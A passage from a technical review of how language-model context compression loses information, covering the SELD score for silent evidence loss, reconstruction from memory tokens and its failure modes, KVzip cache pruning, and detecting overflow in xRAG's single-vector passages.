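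In one test case, the question was whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. Olmo-3-7B, one of the reader models, answered "No" with the full context. It gave the same answer when the sentence about Lang's birthplace was deleted, and when an equally long sentence about an expedition he led was deleted instead. SELD was correctly higher for the first deletion (0.0034) than for the second (0.0009), but Jensen–Shannon divergence was thousands of times larger for the second, which was harmless. The researchers chose this case as an illustration. Among the pairs with unchanged answers, SELD correctly ordered 535 that Jensen–Shannon divergence did not, but in 528 pairs SELD scored the evidence deletion no higher than the harmless one.

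Annotators marked which sentences support an answer, but the answer may not depend on every one of them. MuSiQue offers a stricter test because it labels each context as answerable or unanswerable. The researchers compared each unanswerable context with an equally long one that kept all the key paragraphs. SELD gave the unanswerable context the higher score more often than Jensen–Shannon divergence did, by 7.8 points on average. For correct answers that survived in the unanswerable context, SELD passed 67.2% of comparisons and the divergence passed 58.1%. This group is the closest match to the travel guide, but it had only 141 distinct questions and the difference could be due to chance, so SELD's advantage in such cases is less certain than the main result suggests.

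### Results inside compressed texts

Real compressors rarely delete just one sentence. LLMLingua-2, for example, drops words throughout a text without seeing the question. The researchers started from its output and made two edited versions. The first left out all the remaining words of the supporting sentences, and the second left out the same number of unrelated words that the compressor had rated about equally important. They then filled the gaps in both with words the compressor had discarded, so that all the prompts had the same length.

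They made a simpler test for Provence, a compressor that keeps or drops whole sentences. The test deletes either a supporting sentence or an equally long unrelated one. The pass rates below include pairs in which the answer changed.

| Setting | Pairs | SELD | Jensen–Shannon | Adapted LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2, 25% of text kept | 6,491 | 75.9% | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| LLMLingua-2, 50% kept | 3,702 | 83.2% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
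| LLMLingua-2, 75% kept | 801 | 89.7% | 75.9% | 73.9% |
| Provence | 258 | 73.3% | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| LLMLingua-2, 50% kept, fifth reader model | 682 | 83.1% | 71.4% | 62.3% |

At the 50% setting, removing the supporting words lowered the F1 of the readers' answers by 25 to 34 points more than removing the unrelated words did. On questions where the reader gave the same answer from the original, the compressor's output and both edited versions, SELD passed 77.6% of comparisons, against 63.9% for Jensen–Shannon divergence. SELD's lead was smaller when the answers changed.

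At 50%, exact matching produced a valid pair for only 3,702 of 9,656 combinations of question and reader model. The questions that qualified tended to have fewer supporting words or shorter contexts than the rest. SELD's lead held across the range of support sizes with enough questions to check, but results might differ on the questions that could not be matched. With Provence, too few pairs had unchanged answers to support any conclusion about silent loss.

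### A signal in the unlikely answers

The researchers then calculated the same score on parts of the vocabulary, ranking tokens by their probability given the original context. For this analysis, they used single-sentence deletions where the answer did not change, and averaged the scores slightly differently from the main result.

| Tokens used | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 most likely | 73.2% |
| 100 most likely | 78.6% |
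| 1,000 most likely | 81.0% |
| All | 82.3% |
| All except the 1,000 most likely | 82.4% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence passed 68.9% of the same comparisons, so comparing the pattern worked better than comparing the probabilities, even on ten tokens. Leaving out the 1,000 most likely tokens did not worsen the results, so the signal does not depend on any answer the model was likely to give.

Earlier work makes this less surprising. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and examined the model's next-token probabilities later in the text. With distance from the changed word, a common divergence measure could fall to zero even though the probabilities still differed in their less significant digits. The researchers explain that such measures depend mainly on the most likely tokens, while much of the information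 about earlier text is in the unlikely ones.

A model calculates all its token scores from its final activation, which has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that the probabilities of a limited set of tokens can therefore encode everything in that activation, provided the tokens are different enough from each other. They estimate that about 4,600 probabilities would be enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose vocabulary has 100,277 tokens. So removing 1,000 tokens from a large vocabulary leaves plenty from which to recover the same activation.

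Lei and Liu confirmed the connection by measuring the angle between the final activations. This measure passed 82.5% of the comparisons with unchanged answers, compared with 82.7% for SELD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SELD therefore seems to detect a change in the model's final activation from the model's output probabilities alone.

The effect of temperature also supports this explanation. Raising the temperature from 1 to 16 makes Jensen–Shannon divergence depend less on the most likely tokens. On the development data, this improved its detection of silent loss by 4.1 to 20.6 points and brought it close to SELD, as expected from the formula. But in four of the eight combinations of dataset and reader model, the higher temperature made the divergence worse at detecting changed answers.

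### LUMINA and the use of context

The adapted LUMINA score in the tables comes from *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025), a method originally designed to detect hallucinations in systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. The method is based on the premise that an answer is suspect if it relies heavily on the model's prior knowledge and little on the documents.

LUMINA measures how much a model uses retrieved documents by calculating its next-token probabilities twice, once with those documents and once with random ones. If the probabilities hardly differ, the retrieved documents had little influence. The distance between the two sets of probabilities accounts for meaning, so moving probability to a similar word counts for less than moving it to an unrelated one. The method uses only the 100 most likely tokens to save time.

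To measure the use of prior knowledge, LUMINA reads off a provisional prediction from each layer of the model. A prediction that settles only in the late layers is a sign that the model is adding knowledge of its own. The hallucination score for each token of the answer is

H = λ · I − (1 − λ) · E

where I is the use of prior knowledge, E is the use of the documents, and λ is set to 0.5. The score for the whole answer is the average over its tokens.

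Yeh and colleagues report that LUMINA reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth, a human-labelled dataset, and 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Its advantage over simpler methods varied. With one of the three models tested on HalluRAG, LUMINA reached 0.915 and a basic measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.910.

LUMINA also misses isolated errors in long answers. The researchers had GPT-5 classify 50 hallucinations that the method had missed, and GPT-5 attributed 64% of them to low scores on summarisation tasks. Most of each summary came from the documents, so the average score stayed low despite the false part.

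Lei and Liu's adaptation uses only the document half of LUMINA, applies it only to the first token of the answer, and compares the original context with the compressed one instead of with random documents. Its pass rate of 66.7% is therefore not a fair measure of the full method, which might help with silent loss where SELD cannot. With the "Drive on the right" line missing, the model would probably answer "the right" whether it had the shortened guide or a random document. This would suggest that the answer was a default, and the comparison would not require the original guide. Lei and Liu did not test LUMINA in this way.

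### Using SELD on a single text

SELD needs the original context, the question and the model's output probabilities. The system usually has the original context when it compresses it. It may not have the question, since an agent's summary of its history has to serve many later decisions. An organisation can get probabilities from models it runs itself, but commercial services often restrict them. Morris and colleagues describe a service that returned only the five most likely tokens.

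SELD adds little computing time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reader model and prompts of 150 to 512 tokens, it took about 30 milliseconds per compressed text and a similar time for the original. All five reader models were open, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions were in English and required several facts. It is unknown whether the signal is as strong in much larger models.

SELD is a poor replacement for answer agreement when compression loses the answer. The researchers tested this on compressed texts from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, and counted an answer as lost if the model did reasonably well with the original text but got nothing right with the compressed one.

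| Check | AUROC for lost answers |
|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 0.967–0.978 |
| Drop in the answer's likelihood | 0.814–0.839 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.812–0.832 |
| SELD | 0.718–0.786 |

This is nearly the reverse of the order for silent loss, so the two kinds of check work best together. When the task was to find both changed answers and silent losses in held-out development data, averaging the rankings from SELD and answer agreement raised AUROC by 0.028 over SELD alone and by 0.162 over answer agreement alone.

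Setting a threshold for an alarm is harder, because the 82.7% comes from paired comparisons and SELD has no common scale across questions. Losing Herbert Lang's birthplace produced a score of 0.0034, but a harmless edit could produce the same score on another question. Lei and Liu tried to correct for this by dividing each score by the score for deleting an unrelated sentence from the same context. This lowered SELD's AUROC for detecting lost answers by 0.050 with one reader model and 0.078 with another.

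The advantage over other scores also disappeared when the researchers compared LLMLingua-2's outputs without matched edits. They took pairs of outputs with unchanged answers and similar overall lengths, and checked whether the one with less supporting text had the higher score. SELD, Jensen–Shannon divergence and the adapted LUMINA score all performed close to chance, at 44% to 56% across settings.

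SELD did better than the divergence on natural outputs from Provence that had clearly either kept or lost their evidence. The researchers also asked a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, whether the passages alone contained enough information to answer the question. This simple check beat SELD in 8 of 23 comparisons and lost in 4, with no clear difference in the other 11.

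## Rebuilding a text from a few memory tokens

When a compressor deletes sentences, a person or a larger model can still read what remains and judge whether it supports an answer. Nobody can read memory tokens that way, so the obvious substitute is to have a model rebuild the text from them and compare the result with the source. This comparison needs no labels and is useful enough that many memory-token systems are trained with it. But it has the same weakness as the scores for written summaries: a rebuilt text can match its source closely on average and still get an important fact wrong.

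### The compressor and the decoder

Most systems use two language models. The *compressor* turns the source into memory tokens, and the *decoder*, this field's usual name for the reconstructor, writes the text back out. *When Less is More* (2026) describes a typical design:

1. Cut the source into segments of 256 tokens.
2. Add M learned placeholder vectors to the end of each segment and run the compressor over all of it. Because the placeholders come last, attention can bring material into them from every earlier token in the segment.
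3. Keep only the final-layer activations at the placeholder positions. These are the memory tokens.
4. Convert them to the decoder's format and put them at the start of its input.
5. Have the decoder predict the original segment token by token, and adjust the compressor to make the correct tokens more probable. The decoder itself stays frozen.

If a segment has L tokens, the compression rate is

ρ = L / M

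so 64, 16 and 4 memory tokens per segment give rates of 4, 16 and 64. The training signal is the *reconstruction loss*:

Loss = −Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, Z)

where xₜ is token number t of the source and Z is the set of memory tokens. This is the number of bits needed to encode the source for someone who already has the memory tokens and the decoder. A loss of zero would mean that nothing is missing. Training also includes a second loss of the same form for the following segment, so that the memory tokens help the decoder continue the text as well as repeat it.

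Researchers also use this task to test finished systems. *CCF* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures information loss by giving the decoder a "repeat" marker and scoring how closely it reproduces the input.

The design grew out of two systems from 2023, which Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*. AutoCompressors read a long document segment by segment and accumulate summary vectors. The In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE) simplified this into a compressor and a decoder, and many later systems are based on it. Some of these, such as xRAG, reduce a whole passage to a single vector.

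### How much fits in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov and colleagues tested the most text a vector can hold. They adjusted a separate vector for each text, without using a compressor, until a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. One vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and 16 vectors could hold 7,168 tokens for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Compressors that work on any text usually reach a compression ratio of at most 10 before they lose content, according to *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026).

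Kuratov and colleagues found that bits are a better measure of this capacity than tokens. Their measure, *information gain*, is the text's total cross-entropy without the vector minus its total with the vector, the same subtraction that the Information Difference uses for written summaries. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, vectors held an average of 1,438 tokens from books, with an information gain of about 4,400 bits, or three bits per token. The model's prior knowledge supplied the rest of the information needed to reconstruct the text.

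Those experiments also showed how misleading a low loss can be. The loss is computed with *teacher forcing*, which means that the decoder is given the correct earlier tokens at every step, even if it predicted different ones. Three Llama models predicted about 99% of the tokens correctly with teacher forcing, but reproduced less than 1% of the text without it. The few errors with teacher forcing were mostly at the very beginning. The second token was wrong in every text and the first was wrong in at least 86% of them, so without teacher forcing the models were continuing from wrong tokens almost from the start.

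Tarasov and colleagues solved this by adding one token at a time until the reconstruction was no longer perfect. But even vectors that reproduced their text perfectly were of little use for other tasks. Putting one in front of a multiple-choice question lowered the model's accuracy, even when the input also included the original text. On tasks where the model had to write an answer, its performance collapsed almost completely. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting the text but doesn't store the content in a form the model can use. Reconstruction can therefore show that information is present, but it is little evidence that the model can use it.

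### Larger compressors change more facts

*When Less is More* tested whether reconstruction scores track faithfulness to the source. The researchers trained compressors from nine models, with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, each at compression rates of 4, 16 and 64. They used the same eight-billion-parameter Llama decoder throughout. Larger compressors learned faster and reached a lower training loss, but beyond a few billion parameters their reconstructions became less faithful.

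The researchers describe two kinds of error. In *knowledge overwriting*, the reconstruction replaces a fact in the source with one that a model's training makes more likely. "The white strawberry" becomes "the red strawberry", and a blue-banded bee becomes a honey bee. The reconstructor in the four-fact example made the same error by always filling in the usual answer. In *semantic drift*, the reconstruction stays on topic but changes how things are related. "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice", and a sentence in which the dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin, becomes one in which only Thorin is funny.

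To test for overwriting, they used texts with facts that contradict common knowledge, such as Einstein being born in France. They compressed and rebuilt each text, then asked a question about the altered fact, with the real-world answer among the options. There were 1,954 such questions. To test for drift, they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write 20 questions about each of 1,047 texts. The questions covered, for example, who did what, which noun a pronoun referred to and what a qualifier applied to.

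The table shows results at a rate of 16. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the source, and the other columns show the proportion of correct answers.

| Compressor | BLEU | Altered facts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
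| Llama 1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Of the four Llama compressors, the 90B model had the highest BLEU score but did worst on altered facts and relations. Among the Qwen models, BLEU hardly changed while accuracy on both fell sharply at 32B. Models with three or four billion parameters did best or close to it, and at a rate of 64 the smallest compressors were clearly worse than these mid-sized ones, so accuracy did not decline steadily with size.

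The errors also affected later tasks. On MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, a model given the original text had an F1 of 33. With text rebuilt at a rate of 4, the score dropped to 24 for the 0.6B Qwen compressor and 15 for the 32B one. With no text, it was 9.

A decoder too weak to read a large compressor's output doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers paired the 32B compressor with a 32B decoder, it still did worse on all the question sets than a 4B compressor with a 4B decoder, despite a better reconstruction score (0.86 against 0.79). Among the smaller Qwen models, the mid-sized compressor also kept its advantage over the 8B one when the researchers trained them on scientific abstracts instead of web pages.

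Some features of the tests make the size of the effect uncertain:

- The researchers discarded questions that all five Qwen compressors had handled well, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary text. The BLEU scores came from general web text.
- Answers to the relation questions had to match the source word for word, so a harmless paraphrase could count as an error.
- The 11B and 90B Llama models are image-and-text models with the image part removed. The drop between 3B and 11B may partly reflect this difference, although it cannot explain the drop in the Qwen family.
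- The researchers used the same learning rate for every size, which may not have suited the largest models.

### Effective rank and conditional entropy

The researchers then looked for signs of these errors in the memory tokens. For overwriting, they used *effective rank*, which estimates how many independent directions the memory vectors make real use of. They stacked the vectors into a matrix and calculated its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each direction. Then

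effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Effective rank rose with size, from 857 for the 0.6B Qwen compressor to 1,169 for the 32B one. During training, effective rank rose and then fell. After the peak, a higher rank was associated with lower accuracy on altered facts. The researchers suggest that a large compressor spreads its memory over a wider range of related meanings, which leaves "red" close enough to compete with "white".

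The results for finished compressors support this only weakly. Most of the increase in effective rank came between 0.6B and 4B, where accuracy on altered facts hardly changed. From 4B to 32B, effective rank rose by less than 10% while accuracy dropped from 0.83 to 0.67. Larger models also have longer vectors, so effective rank fell from 84% to 23% of the available directions. A user therefore could not judge from a single effective-rank figure whether a compressor is faithful.

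Changing the rank directly gave somewhat better evidence. When the researchers removed mainly the weakest directions from the 8B compressor's memory tokens, accuracy rose from 0.893 to 0.910 on one set of altered facts and from 0.729 to 0.745 on relations. Removing stronger directions as well lowered these scores to 0.780 and 0.669, so the stronger directions held information from the source.

For drift, the researchers used *conditional entropy*, the decoder's average uncertainty about the next token when it has the memory tokens and the correct text so far:

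Hₜ = −Σ P(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, Z) log₂ P(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, Z)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a source begins "The doctor called the nurse". If, after "The", the decoder gives "doctor" a probability of 55% and "nurse" 45%, the entropy is 0.99 bits, and the memory tokens barely determine who made the call. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

Larger compressors had higher conditional entropy than mid-sized ones, and higher entropy was associated with lower accuracy on relations. But the entropy formula does not include the correct answer. A decoder that is wrongly 99% sure the strawberry was red has an entropy of 0.08 bits, the same as one that is 99% sure of the right colour. The measure can therefore miss cases where a model confidently replaces a detail from the original text.

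Higher entropy is also hard to reconcile with the larger compressors' lower training loss. If a decoder's probabilities are accurate, its average entropy equals its average cross-entropy, so the two should fall together. Training loss also covers the following segment, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The researchers present both measures as diagnostic and do not claim that these measures fully explain the errors.

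### Why the average hides a changed fact

A single fact has as little effect on the reconstruction loss as on the scores for written summaries. Suppose compressor A leaves 0.10 bits of surprisal on each of a segment's 256 tokens, for a total of 25.6 bits. Compressor B leaves 0.06 bits on 255 of the tokens but 5 bits on the word "white", for a total of 20.3 bits. B has the lower loss, but its decoder gives "white" a probability of only 3%, compared with 93% for A's decoder, and may well write "red" instead.

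Teacher forcing hides errors in relations in a similar way. Suppose the original text is "The doctor called the nurse", but the decoder predicts "The nurse called the doctor". The loss is high at the first noun, but the test then supplies the correct word, "doctor", and "nurse" is easy to predict after "The doctor called the". The loss is therefore high for only about one token, even though the decoder's sentence reverses the meaning. A score based only on which words appear would show no error, because both sentences contain the same words.

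### Why the loss rises on unfamiliar text

A high loss does not always mean that the memory tokens have lost something. Lv and colleagues divide the loss into the unpredictability of the text and the mismatch between the text and what the decoder is able to predict. They treat the first part as H(X), the entropy of the source, and describe it as a minimum. That would be correct for a decoder without memory tokens, but perfect memory tokens could bring the loss to zero. With the memory tokens included, the division becomes

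average loss = H(X | Z) + D = H(X) − I(X; Z) + D

H(X | Z) is the information about the text that is missing from the memory tokens. D is the mismatch, the extra reconstruction loss from a decoder whose probabilities are wrong given those tokens. Suppose 50 bits are missing on average for both news stories and dialect poems. If the decoder's mismatch is 10 bits for the stories and 150 for the poems, the reconstruction losses are 60 and 200 bits, even though the same amount of information is missing. Less predictable text also has a higher H(X), so a fixed number of memory tokens may really leave out more of its information.

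To study the mismatch, Lv and colleagues trained small models from scratch, some on web pages and others mostly on scientific papers, code and mathematics. They then paired these 500-million-parameter models as compressors and decoders, with a compression rate of 4. F1 here measures how much the words of the reconstruction and the source overlap.

| Text to rebuild | Compressor's background | Decoder's background | F1 | BLEU |
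|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | web | web | 81.6% | 42.1% |
| Web | technical | web | 75.9% | 34.7% |
| Web | web | technical | 69.4% | 27.0% |
| Technical | technical | technical | 56.2% | 14.2% |
| Technical | technical | web | 47.7% | 13.4% |
| Technical | web | technical | 46.3% | 9.7% |

On web text, the wrong decoder did more harm than the wrong compressor. The researchers retrained the compressor for every pairing, so the scores reflect both what the compressor stored and what the decoder could recover. In an extreme case, a decoder trained only on random characters produced random characters, and all its scores were close to zero.

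An alarm threshold set on web pages would therefore flag many technical documents, even when the compressor and decoder both had a technical background. Information gain partly solves this problem. Without memory tokens, the loss is H(X) + D₀, where D₀ is the decoder's mismatch in that case. Subtracting the loss with memory tokens leaves

information gain = I(X; Z) + D₀ − D

The source's own unpredictability cancels out, but the mismatch cancels only if it is the same in both cases.

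### Where compressors lose information

Reconstruction loss is more useful for comparing designs built on the same model. Ye and colleagues compared several compressors based on Llama-3.2-3B and found that those with a higher reconstruction loss also did worse on six question-answering datasets. *When Less is More* varied the size of the underlying model, which may be why its results were the opposite.

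Ye and colleagues also looked for the layers where useful information fades. They trained a separate small compressor on the activations of each layer and measured how well a decoder could answer questions from each compressor's output. The last layer, where the typical design gets its memory tokens, gave the worst results. They found a similar pattern when they restricted their own system, ComprExIT, to one layer of a 16-layer model.

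| Layers used | Average F1 on questions |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings only | 44.5 |
| Layer 5 | 61.4 |
| Layer 9 | 63.9 |
| Layer 14 | 60.7 |
| Last layer | 49.4 |
| All layers, weighted | 66.6 |

These scores measure how usable the information is. The last layer prepares the model's next prediction, so it may still contain details that a small compressor cannot extract.

A second weakness is that each memory token gathers information independently. In ICAE, many memory tokens attended to the same passages and barely covered others. In one text, most of them attended heavily to "Broncos" but very little to the name "Marcus". ComprExIT instead divides the source among its memory tokens according to a shared plan, which limits how much each one can take in. Replacing this plan with ordinary attention over nearby tokens lowered F1 from 66.6 to 61.9.

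Memory tokens might also score well just because they suit one decoder. To check this, Ye and colleagues trained a new, small decoder from scratch on each system's frozen memory tokens. Its loss was 0.9 bits per token with ComprExIT and 6.2 with ICAE. The low loss is good evidence that ComprExIT's memory tokens contain a lot of the source. The high loss is weaker evidence that ICAE's do not, because ICAE with its original decoder reached an F1 of 65.9 on the questions, compared with 23.3 for the same base model answering without the text or any training. Much of what ICAE's memory tokens held must have been in a form that the new decoder had not learned to decode.

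### Using reconstruction to decide what to keep

Reconstruction can also guide compression directly. For every token it reads, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, per attention unit in each layer, and attends to them when processing later tokens. This *KV cache* grows with the text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KVzip* that the cache for 120,000 tokens takes about 33 GB in one 14-billion-parameter model, more than the model itself.

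KVzip removes the entries that matter least for repeating the text. After the model has read the source, the software adds the instruction "Repeat the previous context:" followed by the source again, in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. It records how much attention the repeated tokens pay to each entry in the cache and gives entry j the score

Sⱼ = max over i of Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from input token i to that entry. The entries with the lowest scores go. An entry survives if even one token relied on it heavily, so a detail that matters only once can still get a high score. An average would dilute it.

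The method works without the user's question, so the same reduced cache can serve many questions. In models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues removed up to 70% of the cache entries with little loss of accuracy. Methods that select entries for one question did clearly worse on later questions, even when they removed only 10% of the entries.

The main drawback is the extra computation needed for the second reading. *EchoPress* (2026) reports that KVzip's compression takes 2.1 to 2.2 times as long as the original reading. In *KV²*, Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026) reduce this computation by using a score that takes little compute to pick out informative tokens, then rereading only those. On one long-text benchmark, with 2% of the cache left, their method beat the next best by more than 40 percentage points.

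KVzip calculates its scores with the full cache in place, so they rank the entries but do not measure what the model can still recover after some are removed. Kim and colleagues also note that when the model repeats a text, it relies partly on what it learned in training and so uses the cache less. In principle, the scores should therefore favour unusual facts, which the model cannot predict without the cache. Their benchmarks cover question answering, retrieval, reasoning and code, but not facts altered to contradict what the model would predict.

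### What helps

The best-supported way to detect overwriting is to alter facts in a text and then ask about them. In *When Less is More*, this test revealed errors that BLEU had missed. It needs no labelling because the developer who alters the facts already knows the right answers. However, it measures how a compressor tends to behave and cannot confirm that the memory tokens for a particular document are accurate.

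The same study supports choosing a mid-sized compressor when exact facts matter. Removing the weakest directions from the memory tokens helped a little, but the researchers tried it on only one compressor. Changing the relative weights of the two training losses did not solve the problem. For the 0.6B and 4B models they tested, equal weights were already about the best.

Other evidence suggests that memory tokens should be trained on more than reconstruction. In *Latent Context Compilation*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) optimised a separate set of memory tokens for each document. When they trained the tokens only for reconstruction, the model could repeat the text but scored about zero out of five on questions, worse than with no text at all. They then added general requests unrelated to the document, and trained the tokens so that the model would respond as it did with the full text. The score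 rose to 1.89 with 1,000 of these requests and approached the full-text score with 8,000. Additional reconstruction training made the answers worse with 2,000 requests but better with 8,000.

This remedy also needs no labels, because it uses the model's own responses as the target. The evidence is limited to five long texts from each main dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. The tests by Li and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues measure whether a model can answer ordinary questions from its memory tokens, so neither remedy has yet been tested on the altered facts that revealed the large compressors' weaknesses.

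## Warning signs inside a single compressed vector

Rebuilding a text from its memory tokens means running a language model for every check. If a vector's own numbers showed that it held too little of its source, checking would take much less computation. Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues looked for such signs in xRAG, a system that replaces a whole passage with one vector, in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

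xRAG reuses something that search systems already store. A typical system keeps an embedding of every passage, finds the ones closest to the embedding of the question, and gives the text of those passages to the reader model. In *xRAG* (2024), the reader model gets the stored embedding instead of the text. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts the embedding into the model's input format, so a passage that averages 175 tokens takes up the space of one. Only the projector learns. It first trains on helping the frozen model reproduce the passage, and then on helping it answer questions as it would with the full text.

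Mistral-7B scored 65.8% on TriviaQA when given xRAG's compressed vector and 65.9% when given the full passage. But it scored 57.1% with no passage, so it could already answer most of the questions from prior knowledge. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, it scored 27.0% with no passage, 34.1% with the vector and 38.8% with the full passage.

### What counts as overflow

Belikova and colleagues call the failure they want to detect *token overflow*. A vector overflows for a question when the reader model answers correctly from the full passage and wrongly from the vector:

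overflow = 1 if correct(passage) = 1 and correct(vector) = 0; otherwise 0

They kept only the questions the model answered correctly from the full passage. Checking an answer requires the dataset's reference answer, so the definition depends on labels.

Single vectors optimised for one text have held over a thousand tokens, so a failure on a 175-token passage probably reflects how xRAG produces its vector rather than a limit on what a vector can hold. The word "overflow" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the vector is too full.

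A wrong answer is also an imperfect sign of lost information. *LatentPress* (2026), a study of another compressor, lists six kinds of failure that appear as compression increases. The researchers attribute only one of them, a well-formed answer with the wrong fact, to lost information. The others include blank outputs, endless repetition and stray formatting. A correct answer doesn't reliably show that the information survived either, because of the silent evidence loss that Lei and Liu describe.

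### Three measures of a vector's shape

Belikova and colleagues expected an informative vector to have some structure and an overflowed one to look more like noise. They tested three statistics calculated from the vector alone, without the question or labels.

*Hoyer sparsity* measures how far a vector's size is concentrated in a few entries:

H(v) = (√d − ‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of entries, ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖v‖₂ is the vector's ordinary length. The result is 0 when all entries are equally large and 1 when only one differs from zero. For example, (4, −3, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 2, 1) both have a length of 5, but their absolute values add up to 7 and 9:

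H(4, −3, 0, 0) = (2 − 7/5) / (2 − 1) = 0.6

H(4, −2, 2, 1) = (2 − 9/5) / (2 − 1) = 0.2

The researchers expected informative vectors to resemble the first and overflowed vectors the second.

*Spectral entropy* treats the list of entries like a short sound recording. A cosine transform splits it into waves of different frequencies, and pᵢ is the share of the total energy at frequency i:

S(v) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

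The entropy is low when a few frequencies have most of the energy, and close to its maximum for random noise.

*Excess kurtosis* is high when a few entries lie much further from the average than the rest:

K(v) = average of (vⱼ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

where μ is the mean of the entries and σ their standard deviation. Entries that follow a bell curve give a value of about 0, which is what the researchers expected from an overflowed vector. A vector with 99 zeros and a single 1 has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

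All three statistics depend on the coordinates a model uses for its vectors. Applying the same rotation to every vector could turn (4, −3, 0, 0) into (5, 0, 0, 0), raising its sparsity from 0.6 to 1. This adds no information, since the opposite rotation recovers the original. Shuffling the entries could likewise change the spectral entropy without adding information.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates should in theory have no special meaning, but they found that some do in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm. *From Attention to Activation* reports that a different training algorithm and a small change to the attention formula together cut the kurtosis of a model's activations from 1,657 to 3.1. A high kurtosis can therefore reflect how a model was trained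 as well as what a vector contains.

### Detecting compression but not loss

Simple classifiers using these statistics did separate xRAG vectors from the vectors of ordinary tokens, with an AUROC above 0.95. In nearly all comparisons, xRAG vectors had lower sparsity and kurtosis, which the researchers had associated with overflow.

The spectral entropy of xRAG vectors differed by 87% from that of tokens in uncompressed prompts, but by only about 0.1% from that of other tokens in the same compressed prompt. The direction of the difference is unclear because the study's text describes xRAG's entropy as higher, while the formula for the percentages implies that it was lower. If it was lower, xRAG vectors look more structured by this measure but noisier by the other two.

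Recognising that a vector is compressed does not help much, because the system already knows which vectors it has compressed. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) makes the related point that, even if vectors standing in for networks of linked facts differ between inputs, this variation does not show what the vectors represent or whether the model uses it.

### Passage features and attention

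Belikova and colleagues also tested whether some passages are harder to compress than others. They measured each passage's length, its perplexity under the reader model, and its *compressibility*, which is the passage's size in bytes divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. A repetitive passage has high compressibility and should lose less information.

A third group of signals came from the reader model's attention. The researchers measured how much the question's tokens attended to the compressed vector, both on average and relative to other tokens, and how widely their attention was spread. These signals take the question into account, but computing them requires running the reader model.

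Finally, the researchers trained probes on the vectors themselves. One kind of probe took only the passage's vectors as input, and another also took the question's. The table shows AUROCs for predicting overflow, including those on SQuADv2, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Signal | Reader model needed? | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape statistics | no | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
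| Shape statistics, inside the reader | yes | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Length, perplexity, compressibility | for perplexity | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Attention | yes | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trained probe, passage only | no | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Trained probe, passage and question | no | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Same probe, inside the reader | yes | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The probes learned from labelled examples, each marked as overflow or not by checking answers against a reference. Their scores show how far the label-free signals fall short of a detector trained with labels.

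Even the results in the first four rows depend on labels. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the same overflow labels to set the weight and sign of each statistic. Someone without labels would have to guess these, and would probably do no better than the figures shown. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) likewise uses the sparsity and kurtosis of activations, alongside many other features, as inputs to a hallucination detector.

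The passage features may have done poorly because the passages were all fairly short. The researchers suggest that length and compressibility could matter more with longer texts or heavier compression.

Attention has a different weakness, because a model can attend heavily to a vector without getting much from it. Tarasov and colleagues optimised vectors for one text each and found that the vector attracted 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers. When they blocked attention to the vector one layer at a time, blocking the layers with the most attention had little effect on reconstruction or multiple-choice accuracy, whereas blocking the earliest layers badly damaged reconstruction.

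### One vector, many questions

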